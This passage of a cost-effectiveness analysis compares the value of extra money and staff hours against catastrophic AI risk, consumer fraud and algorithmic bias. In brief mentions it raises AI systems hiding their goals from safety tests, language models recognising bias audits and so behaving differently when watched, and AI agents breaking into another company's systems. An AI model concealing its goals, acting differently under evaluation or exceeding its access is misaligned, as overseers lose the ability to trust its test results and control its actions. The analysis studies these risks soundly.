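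Todd's numbers fit a logarithmic curve on which every tenfold increase in total spending removes one percentage point of risk. At Ord's total risk of one in six, that implies an elasticity of about 0.03. Hazem's 5% per doubling implies about 0.07, and the 2023 model implies 0.09 if the risk is 20%. In the toy case, with a 1% risk and $10 billion of spending, elasticities from 0.03 to 0.09 give costs of roughly $4,200 down to $1,400 per life, compared with $12,500 at an elasticity of 0.01.

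This agreement is weak evidence because all three figures are guesses from the effective altruism movement, whose members read and borrow from each other. Hazem took the 5% from a forum comment. The figures also depend on the curve being smooth. If safety depends on a few breakthroughs, another thousand researchers might achieve nothing for years and then solve most of the problem, or never solve it.

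### How 2026 changed the next dollar

The strongest argument for work on catastrophic AI risk used to be that it was neglected. Shulman and Thornley put spending on it at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff expect to direct about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, their main funding partner. They also advise dozens of other funders, some of whom have billions to give. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold rise in spending means the next dollar does about a tenth as much as before.

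Spending $1 billion a year for ten years adds up to the toy case's $10 billion. That total leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies and government institutes, which would raise S, but some of the grants may go to work that has little to do with catastrophe, which would lower it.

Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that this is a projection and that it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. The money would be spread across every kind of cause, but if a tenth of it went to catastrophic AI risk, philanthropic spending on that risk would rise from about $1 billion a year to $5 billion. Under logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do a fifth as much good as it does now.

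Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half of the staff take part in a donation-matching programme, and that early employees could have their gifts matched three to one. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion.

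A stake adds to S only when its owner spends it on reducing the risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. But the company plans to keep its safety research in-house, and it gives help for workers who lose out because of AI as an example of what the fund might pay for. If the fund spent 5% of its value each year on that help, $3.75 billion a year would go to a present harm. The new wealth could therefore make both job losses and catastrophic risk less neglected, and nobody yet knows which will receive more.

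The money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) considers the chance that leading AI companies lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10% and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that large donors other than AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation also hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash would hit most of the field's funders at once.

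A donor whose money doesn't depend on AI shares could do unusually well by saving some of it for such a crash. Another comment suggested, though, that funding might matter less then, presumably because AI would advance more slowly and leave more time. Stan also warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into another company's systems, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

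### When people are scarcer than money

Extra money has no effect until somebody finds a use for it. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million, or about $9,000 to $18,500 per working hour. A new grantmaker who made that money just 10% more effective would add as much value per hour as $900 to $1,850 in extra grants, far more than the hour costs.

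Coefficient Giving's staff closed one open call for proposals to free up time for designing projects and recruiting people to lead them. This takes them much more work per dollar. Its *Project Tailwind* is a call for founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to spend. At the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount rate, a dollar that waits three years loses about half its value.

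These organisations have an interest in describing a shortage of grantmakers, because Coefficient Giving is trying to hire them and is the main funder of 80,000 Hours. But employers outside these organisations describe a similar problem. Beth Barnes runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider interview, Barnes says METR can raise the money it needs but can't find enough suitable people for its 35-person team, even with salaries of up to $503,000.

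An organisation that offers $503,000 and still can't fill a post presumably values the right person's year at more than that. The salary works out to about $280 an hour, five times the 80,000 Hours rate. Not everyone who wants to help is necessarily worth that much. Hazem cites figures from the training programme MATS showing that applications grow by 80% a year while the number of people who end up doing research grows by only 25%. Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. The field seems to be short of experienced people and of people who can select and manage newcomers, so the regulator's spare analyst may be very valuable to it or of little use.

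Small areas within the field may still be short of money. The September 2025 count lists just one two-person organisation working mainly on the risk of some group or system locking in permanent control. A donor who can judge such projects may find better uses for a dollar than the average use in a $1 billion field.

Companies also control the computing power for the most advanced AI, which donors can't easily buy. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research to make AI more capable. In the model, if the company takes extra computing power for safety from its customers' share and uses it early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the risk starts higher.

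The smaller of those cuts is 11 percentage points, or 110,000 microdooms, about as much as 7,000 research careers would achieve at 16 microdooms each. On these numbers, an official with a 1-in-7,000 chance of bringing about such a rule would do as much expected good as one research career. But the model assumes that safety research builds knowledge that makes AI less dangerous, and Gan had to choose how strong that effect is. The model therefore shows only how much could depend on decisions inside companies if safety research works well.

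### Whether the work lowers the risk

Researchers can test safety methods on current AI models, but only against failures that somebody has defined and can score. A powerful system that hides its goals might not show any such failure, so good test results are weak evidence that the risk of extinction has fallen.

If AI agents take over part of this research, funders who can't find enough researchers could buy computing power instead, and returns on extra funding might fall more slowly than the headcount models predict. An extra hour of human work would then be worth less on problems that agents can solve, and people might be more useful deciding what to measure.

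In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July. But it thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It also judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

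If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as models improve. This suggests that more safety work is needed, but not that it will succeed. The finding also fits poorly with the 2023 model's assumption that the field has already removed about 12 points of risk, although research done now could still pay off in later systems. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one's view of the company should depend on how hard the problem is. In his view, if the company's methods can solve the problem, the remaining task is mostly to carry them out well, but if the problem is far beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. The elasticity also depends on how hard the problem is, and it could be close to zero for every method researchers currently use.

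The effect of extra safety work could even be negative. In the discussion of Hazem's estimate, Dickens said its biggest omission was the possibility of net harm. Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development, and that work on current models may draw people away from more important long-term problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on extinction from AI, thought the whole difficulty was whether the effect was positive or negative. He thought even useless research does harm, because it takes up attention and encourages false hope.

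Hazem suggested adding a 10% chance that safety research raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth, which seems too small a correction for someone who agrees with Dickens that earlier work did harm. Dickens thought a newcomer should first have a theory of why that happened and how to avoid repeating it, and that this mattered more than adjusting the numbers.

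By a rough calculation, even a small acceleration of AI development can cancel the benefit. Suppose an extra year before dangerous AI arrives would let the whole field cut the risk by one percentage point. Each extra day then averts about 27 microdooms, so a career that averts 16 does more harm than good if it brings dangerous AI forward by more than about 14 hours. If the extra year would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, the limit is nearly six days. Most individual researchers probably don't speed up the industry by even 14 hours, but a technique that makes AI products reliable enough for millions of new customers might speed it up by months.

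Gan's results also depend on whether safety research makes AI more capable. If it doesn't, a company in that model can commit computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work, with little downside. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research has for-profit value as well as public benefit, and gives this as the reason for keeping it inside the company. Research of that kind is more likely to speed up AI, and a company would probably pay for much of it anyway. A donor worried about either problem should look first at work that companies have little reason to fund, such as independent tests of their models or theoretical research with no obvious product.

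## What an extra dollar or staff hour buys against fraud

The invented anti-fraud unit prevents $10 of losses for every dollar it spends. Real programmes may not do as well. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of payment scams. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) implies that this rule prevents between 90p and £1.70 of losses for each pound it costs the banks. Some American programmes appear to do much better, but the evidence for them is weaker.

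### Counting the losses

Estimates of Americans' annual fraud losses range from about $16 billion to $196 billion, mainly because most victims never report the fraud. The lowest figure comes from testimony by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, summarised in the law firm Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives the FBI's count of internet crime. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) and the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) add unreported losses.

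| Losses counted | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud reported to the FTC | 2025 | $15.9 billion |
| Internet crime reported to the FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion |
| Part of the FBI total labelled as AI-related | 2025 | $893 million |
| Consumer Federation estimate, all online scams and crimes | 2025 | $148.2 billion |
| Consumer Federation estimate, AI-enabled fraud | 2025 | $6.3 billion |
| FTC low estimate, with unreported losses | 2024 | $31.3 billion |
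| FTC high estimate, with unreported losses | 2024 | $195.9 billion |

Nobody should add the FTC and FBI totals together, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

Both FTC estimates for 2024 start from the same $12.8 billion of reported losses. The high estimate, $196 billion, assumes that the agency's data capture 2% of the money lost by people who lost less than $1,000 and 6.7% of the money lost by everyone else. Those rates come from nine court cases in which a researcher could check which victims had complained. The average victim lost less than $10,000 in all nine, yet losses of $10,000 or more make up 93% of the reported money. The low estimate assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it, which is surely wrong too. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) presents $196 billion as the actual losses behind the $15.9 billion reported in 2025,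 but the FTC calculated that figure for 2024.

The Consumer Federation seems to multiply the FBI's total by about 7.1. Its earlier estimate, in *The Scam Economy* (Winters, 2026), started from the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024. Reported losses and the federation's estimate then both rose by 25.8%. The federation's AI figure is also about seven times the FBI's $893 million, so it probably adds no independent evidence about AI.

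The FBI's $893 million figure for AI-driven scams could be far too low, because victims often can't tell that AI wrote the messages or faked the video. In investment fraud, victims linked AI to $632 million of $8.6 billion in losses. But the $893 million could also be too high, because it covers complaints that "contained references" to AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, and a victim can mention AI without AI having caused the loss. Even where criminals did use AI, some would have stolen the same money without it.

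The share of fraud losses that counts as AI harm matters most to a foundation whose charter limits it to AI. In the FBI total, 4.3% of losses are labelled as AI-related. If the same share of the losses that the hypothetical unit prevents counts as AI harm, the unit's cost per life-equivalent rises from $500,000 to $11.7 million. If half of them count, it is $1 million. A funder without that restriction has no reason to make the adjustment, since victims are no better off if the criminal didn't use AI.

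### What programmes have achieved

Most of the results here are before-and-after comparisons or agencies' own estimates of what victims would otherwise have lost. None is clearly a randomised trial, which would provide the strongest evidence by assigning people or bank branches to a programme by chance.

The FBI's Operation Level Up finds and warns people who are being caught in cryptocurrency investment scams. Since January 2024 it has alerted more than 8,000 people and prevented an estimated $500 million in losses, according to DeltaPlex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025*. In 2025 it reached 3,780 people, 78% of whom hadn't realised they were being scammed. The FBI estimated the savings that year at $225.8 million, or about $60,000 per person.

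Those savings depend on what each person would have done without the warning. Texas Border Business describes one victim who was about to invest an additional $1 million and another who planned to sell her home to invest $500,000. But the FBI has no comparison group of similar victims who got no warning, and the 22% who already knew might have stopped anyway. Warnings also don't always work. WRTV's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* describes a victim who didn't believe the FBI's email and lost everything.

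The FBI's published results don't include what Level Up cost. As a rough guide, Butler Eagle's *FBI reports progress cracking down on crypto scams on Thursday* mentions a separate 123-member FBI team that freezes and seizes stolen cryptocurrency. If Level Up needed as many people, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, it would cost $24.6 million a year. On the FBI's figures, it would prevent $9.20 of losses per dollar spent, or about $1,000 per hour of staff time. If the warning made a difference to only half of the people who hadn't realised they were being scammed, those figures would fall to $3.60 per dollar and $400 per hour. But 123 people would have almost 60 hours to spend on each victim, so the true cost may well be lower.

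An extra agent might also achieve less than the average one. The FBI's claimed savings per person fell from about $66,000 in Level Up's first year to $60,000 in 2025, but that is only slight evidence of diminishing returns. Plenty of work remains, since about 16 people complained to the FBI about such scams in 2025 for every one Level Up warned.

Getting money back after a fraud is harder. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers in fiscal year 2025, and its enforcement actions that year won more than $1.8 billion in redress. If its consumer-protection work costs $200 million a year, an assumed figure, the agency returned about $1.60 and won about $9 in redress for each dollar spent. Not all of this money involves scams, because the cases also cover practices such as hiding rental fees and selling shoes as pain relief. The FTC reports that a dozen cases against impersonators have won just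 over $70 million since 2024, but people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025 alone. Refund totals also don't count any fraud that the cases deterred.

Australia opened its National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023. The centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which combines reports from several bodies, shows losses falling from A$3.1 billion in 2022 to A$2.7 billion in 2023 and A$2.0 billion in 2024, then rising to A$2.18 billion in 2025. Part of the fall came before the centre could have had much effect.

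Australian telecoms companies were also working on the problem. They blocked 493 million scam calls and 154 million scam texts in 2025, and reports of scams by phone call are 74% below their 2021 level. If the centre costs A$20 million a year, which is also an assumption, it would have to account for 2% of the fall since 2022 to cover its cost and 22% to match the invented unit. These figures leave out spending by banks and telecoms companies. The Financial Rights Legal Centre, which represents consumers, responded to the 2025 rise by calling for far more industry investment in prevention.

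The evidence for training bank staff is somewhat better, because researchers compared trained and untrained employees. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, developed a course called BankSafe that teaches tellers to spot customers who are being exploited. Virginia Tech evaluated it for six months at about 500 branches. Trained employees stopped an average of $865 in losses each, compared with $70 for untrained employees. If the course takes an hour and that hour costs $50, it prevents about $16 of losses per dollar spent.

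One large case may explain much of this. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists a single customer who avoided losing $500,000, about half of the trained group's total savings. Without that case, the course would prevent about $7 in losses per dollar spent. AARP describes the comparison group as employees who didn't complete the training, so they may already have been less motivated. Trained staff also reported exploitation four times as often, so part of the gap in savings may come from cases that untrained staff stopped but didn't record.

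### The British refund rule

The British rule is the best basis for a full calculation because Frontier measured both its benefits and its costs. Banks must refund people whom criminals trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a reason to stop the scam. They responded with closer monitoring, customer warnings, specialist teams and payment holds.

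Losses to these scams fell 21% from their 2023 level, a drop of £73 million a year. The banks' extra costs, excluding refunds, were £44 million to £56 million a year. At the midpoint of £50 million, the benefit-cost ratio is 1.46.

Frontier then added £18 million for the likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million for the growth in scams that send money abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. The subtraction is a worst case because it assumes that the rule caused all of that growth. The adjusted benefit is £52 million, which gives a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.04 and a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

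It is hard to know how much of the fall the rule caused, because it applied to every bank at once and left no control group. The five firms that had been receiving the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut it by 23% at most. Frontier takes this as a sign that the incentives worked, which is plausible, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Frontier also thinks fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. If so, the rule's benefit is larger than the fall suggests. The data also don't show what payment holds achieved on their own. A bank could find out by delaying a random selection of suspicious payments and comparing the losses with those on the rest.

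The table converts these ratios into a cost per life-equivalent, using the values for a life given at the start of the comparison (5 million income-weighted units, or a VSL of $14.2 million).

| Programme | Losses prevented per $1 | Cost per life-equivalent, victims earn $50,000 | Victims earn $25,000 | Using the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British refund rule, adjusted | $1.04 | $4.8 million | $2.4 million | $13.7 million |
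| British refund rule, unadjusted | $1.46 | $3.4 million | $1.7 million | $9.7 million |
| Level Up, assumed cost and reduced savings | $3.60 | $1.4 million | $700,000 | $4.0 million |
| Invented anti-fraud unit | $10 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $1.4 million |

The refund rule costs roughly seven to ten times as much per life-equivalent as the invented unit, but it still narrowly passes a government's cost-benefit test.

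People with $500,000 to invest probably earn more than $50,000, which makes Level Up look worse. If the victims earn $100,000, its cost per life-equivalent doubles to $2.8 million. But the table also counts every dollar a person loses equally, when losing the last of their savings hurts more than losing the first. For a retiree with $1 million who planned to spend $50,000 a year for 20 years, losing $800,000 is about twice as bad on the logarithmic scale as the table implies.

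### Displacement, transfers and distress

If criminals recover half of their lost takings by finding other victims, a programme's cost per life-equivalent doubles. In Britain, losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the refund rule doesn't cover, grew from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. Frontier doesn't subtract this growth, because the growth began before the rule and many of these scams are already in the main data. In Australia, losses to investment, romance and remote-access scams fell by A$160 million in 2025, while losses outside the five largest categories rose by A$290 million. Criminals may have switched methods, or agencies may have classified more cases as "other".

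AI could reduce this problem for a programme like Level Up. The House Financial Services Committee reports that as many as 300,000 trafficked people work in scam centres, mostly in Southeast Asia. When each worker can handle only a few conversations, rescuing one victim frees the worker to pursue another. AI chat tools can run thousands of conversations at once, so criminals who use them probably already contact everyone they can reach, and rescuing one victim is less likely to lead them to another.

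Stolen money is also partly a transfer, since the criminal gains what the victim loses. If both count equally, preventing a theft avoids only the victim's distress and the loss of the resources used in the crime. But most people give no weight to a thief's gain, and a national government has little reason to count money that goes to gangs abroad. Lower profits might also mean fewer trafficked workers, and totals of American losses don't include that benefit.

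Refunds are more clearly a transfer. The British rule raised the share of losses that banks refund from 54% to 65%, which gives victims £39 million a year at the banks' expense. Frontier leaves this sum out of the net benefit. With income weighting, some of it would count as a gain if the victims are poorer than the shareholders and customers who ultimately pay.

Dollar totals also omit what fraud does to people's health. The House committee describes Dennis Jones, an 82-year-old who took his own life after an online friend persuaded him to hand over his life savings. The FBI has referred some Level Up victims for suicide intervention. Level Up would have to prevent about 45 suicides among the 3,780 people it warned, or 16 using the VSL, for that benefit to match the $225.8 million it claims for 2025. It seems unlikely that so many of them would have died by suicide, so the money is probably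 still the larger part of the benefit.

Ordinary distress could matter more, because it affects so many people. The number of scam payments in Britain fell by about 59,000 a year. Suppose each avoided payment spared a different person distress equivalent to losing 0.01 healthy years, or less than four days. At $1,000 per person, that adds $59 million, or about £44 million, and raises the adjusted ratio from 1.04 to 1.9. The 0.01 figure is a guess, and some victims make several payments, but even a small allowance for distress changes the result as much as Frontier's worst case for displacement does.

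### Who already pays

Fraud prevention already has many funders. Banks pay for monitoring, telecoms companies pay for call blocking, and police forces and consumer agencies pay for investigations. The House committee counts more than a dozen separate federal centres that take fraud complaints and wants the government to combine them. A donor who pays for bank training may therefore only save the bank money. If banks would have provided four-fifths of the training anyway, BankSafe's $16 per dollar falls to about $3.

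Online platforms have less reason to act. About 30% of British payment fraud by value, and 69% by number of cases, starts on them, but the refund rule makes only the banks pay. According to a Reuters investigation cited by the Consumer Federation of America, Meta projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta also reportedly told staff not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, or about $240 million. The federation is suing Meta, so it isn't a neutral source, but the figures suggest why a platform might tolerate fraud that a bank would try to stop.

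A regulator can change these incentives, and most of the cost falls on companies. Suppose writing and enforcing the British rule took 20 staff-years at £100,000 each, or £2 million, and the rule lasts five years. Using Frontier's unadjusted midpoint, society gains £115 million after subtracting the banks' costs, or about £57 per pound the regulator spends and £3,200 per hour its staff work. With the adjustments, the gain is £10 million, or £5 per pound and £280 per hour. If the true result is at the bottom of Frontier's range, the rule does slight harm overall.

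A philanthropist can't impose such a rule but can fund projects that no single bank has much reason to pay for, such as campaigns to make platforms share the cost of refunds or trials whose results every bank can use. Suppose a £2 million trial of payment delays has a 50% chance of showing British banks how to prevent another £7.3 million of losses a year at no extra cost. The expected saving over five years is about £9 per pound donated, nearly as much as for the hypothetical anti-fraud unit.

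## What an extra dollar or staff hour buys against biased algorithms and job loss

Harm from biased algorithms is harder to measure than harm from fraud, where the money lost can be counted. When software ranks a sick patient as healthy or rejects a good job applicant, often nobody notices, and someone else may benefit from the error. Still, a few researchers have measured both a bias and the effect of correcting it, which is enough to estimate roughly what an hour of this work achieves.

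### A hospital algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

American health systems use software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give very sick people extra attention from nurses and doctors. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used product that ranked patients by how much their care was expected to cost. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so the software underestimated how sick they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those it selected automatically. The share would have been 46.5% if the software had ranked equally sick patients equally.

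The software's fault lay in what it predicted, though it never used anybody's race. Obermeyer and colleagues suggested predicting a mixture of health and cost instead. In the manufacturer's data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Those numbers measure how badly the software ranked people, and a better ranking helps only if it changes who gets care. In the hospital data, 1.3% of patients were in the programme, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised that share to 29.2%. If the manufacturer's 3.7 million patients followed the same pattern, about 4,800 places would go to sicker people.

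To turn this into a benefit per hour, suppose that:

- each reassigned place adds 0.01 healthy years a year on balance, or about four days
- the manufacturer has a 50% chance of adopting the fix
- the fault would otherwise have lasted another five years
- the work takes three staff-years, or 5,400 hours, at $100,000 each.

The expected gain is 120 healthy years, or about eight days of healthy life per staff hour. Each healthy year costs $2,500. If 50 healthy years count as one life, the cost per life-equivalent is $125,000, a quarter of the figure for the hypothetical anti-fraud unit.

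The 0.01 is a guess and could be far too high. A randomised trial published in 2020 found no reduction in hospital readmissions from a care programme for very sick patients in Camden, New Jersey. If extra care does nothing, giving it to different patients won't help. The audit is also famous because it found a large fault that was easy to fix. If only one audit in ten finds such a fault, the cost rises to $1.25 million.

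Fixes could reach many more people, though. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year, and Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate that the bias affected a whole family of algorithms. If one successful audit led to fixes covering 20 million people instead of 3.7 million, the cost would be about $23,000 per life-equivalent.

### Publicly naming the companies

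Researchers can also change products they don't control. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii could tell men from women in photographs. All three programs made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results, then published them in February 2018, naming the companies.

IBM released a new version within 66 days, and the other two companies took about 190. When researchers repeated the test that August, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of these women. The difference suggests the publicity worked, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so we don't know how much they had improved on their own.

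Suppose the audit took two researchers a year, or 3,600 hours and $200,000, and brought the improvement forward by one year. If the products classified 10 million photographs of darker-skinned women in that year, a 20-point fall in the error rate would prevent 2 million mistakes, or about 560 per hour of work. To match the anti-fraud unit's $10 per dollar, each mistake would have to do $1 of harm. A wrong label in a photo app probably does less harm than that. A false face match that leads police to arrest the wrong person does far more, but the audit tested gender labels, which is a different task from matching faces.

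### Bias in current language models

Recent tests of language models find less racial bias in hiring than older evidence suggests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, which was typical of either Black or white Americans. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, advanced applicants with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often, a gap slightly larger than the 1.6 points found in an experiment on human recruiters at 108 large American companies. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points.

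In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models on job applications, loans and emergency medical cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant demographic gap. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first mattered about as much as, or more than, any demographic difference. The loan and medical rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small demographic penalty.

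When asked the purpose of an obvious audit, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Good behaviour in such an audit is weak evidence of behaviour in ordinary use, so Vohra and Ravikiran used disguised tests for their ranking results. Without being asked, the models identified these as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

The results for lending are mixed. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports no significant difference in mortgage approvals between typically white and typically Black names. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports that interest rates differed by race in 51% of cases in the simplest version of its test, and less often when the prompt gave more information about the borrower. *MortarBench* (2026) tested whether models treat bank deposits as foreign because the sender's name isn't English. The gap between English and non-English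 names averaged 58 points, and a better-designed agent reduced it to 33.

Changing the name on an application can't reveal every kind of bias. The hospital algorithm would have passed such a test because it ignored race, and its bias came from predicting cost. Another round of name tests on popular models therefore probably achieves less than it would have in 2023. Testing the tools employers use on real applicants could reveal more, but the companies hold the data. Lawsuits may make some of it public. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Workday, whose screening software many large companies use, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

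### Laws that require audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116. The audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex. The law doesn't require employers to stop using a tool that does badly in its audit.

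Employers have wide discretion to decide whether New York City's AI hiring law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, is named after this problem. The city agency that enforces the law also struggled to find violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI, according to the state comptroller's summary of a December 2025 audit, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors found 17 possible ones in the same group, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

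Assuming each company takes 40 hours to check, the state auditors found one possible violation per 75 hours of work, and the city found one per 1,280 hours. Better inspection could find about 17 times as many violations for the same effort. But a violation here is usually a missing document, and publishing that document might not change any hiring decisions. Illinois takes a more direct approach. Its rules, in force since January, require employers to give notice about AI and ban its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

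### When nobody acts on the check

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, did far more damage than most biased hiring tools. The government used automated data matching to accuse people of being overpaid benefits. The scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which created false debts for people whose earnings varied. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The calculation was simple arithmetic with no machine learning, but more complicated systems can make the same mistake on the same scale.

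Suppose ten people had spent a year, or 18,000 hours in total, checking the method before the launch, with a 10% chance of stopping it. In expectation, they would have prevented A$75 million of wrongful collection, or about A$4,200 per hour. The government later repaid the money, so the lasting harm was the delay, the distress and the loss of trust.

However, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan was probably unlawful, and it went ahead anyway, so another report might have changed nothing. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks many harms of this kind come from a lack of explanations and appeals, which a bias audit doesn't provide. His example is an automated system for detecting welfare fraud in the Netherlands, which caused a scandal that brought down the government. An hour of work by an official who can cancel false debts may do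 more good than an hour spent measuring the error rate.

### Measuring what happens to people

The New York audits report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8, just enough to satisfy a common rule of thumb. An employer could raise the ratio to 1 without helping any women by rejecting ten more men.

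Kasy's alternative is to measure welfare, with more weight on people who are worse off. A funder could write this as

**value of changing a rule = sum of weight × (welfare under the new decision − welfare under the old one)**

over everybody whose decision changes, including the people who lose.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of an online lender, shows why the choice of measure matters. Adding race and gender to the lender's model makes its predictions of default accurate for every group, but it would also reduce approvals for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raise their average interest rates by 0.8 points. The new model is fairer by the accuracy standard but probably worse for Black borrowers by Kasy's, unless enough of the refused loans would have ended in default and left the borrower worse off. American law forbids such a model in any case.

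Kasy's measure also shows that much of the benefit of correcting bias is a transfer. Suppose a fairer hiring tool gives 1,000 jobs to Black applicants that would otherwise have gone to white applicants, and each job is worth $5,000 more than the next-best option. The winners gain $5 million and the losers lose $5 million, so the net gain is zero before weighting by income. If the winners would otherwise earn $40,000 and the losers $50,000, income weighting raises the net gain to $1.25 million.

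The same problem affects mortgages. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, estimate that Latino and Black borrowers pay over $450 million more in interest each year than other equally risky borrowers. In an earlier version (2019), they put the figure at $765 million. Algorithms are probably not the main cause, since the gaps at online lenders were similar to those at other lenders for one large class of loans and smaller for some other classes.

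Suppose 20 enforcement staff cost $4 million a year and remove a tenth of the $450 million gap. Borrowers save $11 per dollar spent, or $1,250 per staff hour. But if the cost shifts to people who earn twice as much as the borrowers, the net gain falls by half, to about $5.60 per dollar. Removing the entire gap would raise the net gain to $56 per dollar, still below the $400 needed to match the toy catastrophe project at $12,500 per life.

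### The value of fair treatment

Most people think discrimination is bad for reasons beyond shifting money from some people to others. A person rejected because of their race has been treated as less worthy, and may reasonably trust employers and banks less afterwards. Narayanan adds that automated interviews can demean everyone who takes them. One video tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when researchers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use these tools mostly for lower-paid work, such as retail and call centre jobs. A tool that treats every group equally badly can pass a bias audit.

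Equity weights partly account for the unfairness of discrimination by counting gains to disadvantaged people more heavily. But weights based on income count a gain to a rich victim of discrimination less than the same gain to a poor applicant rejected for good reasons. A funder could add a separate weight for groups that have long faced discrimination, but income data can't determine how large it should be.

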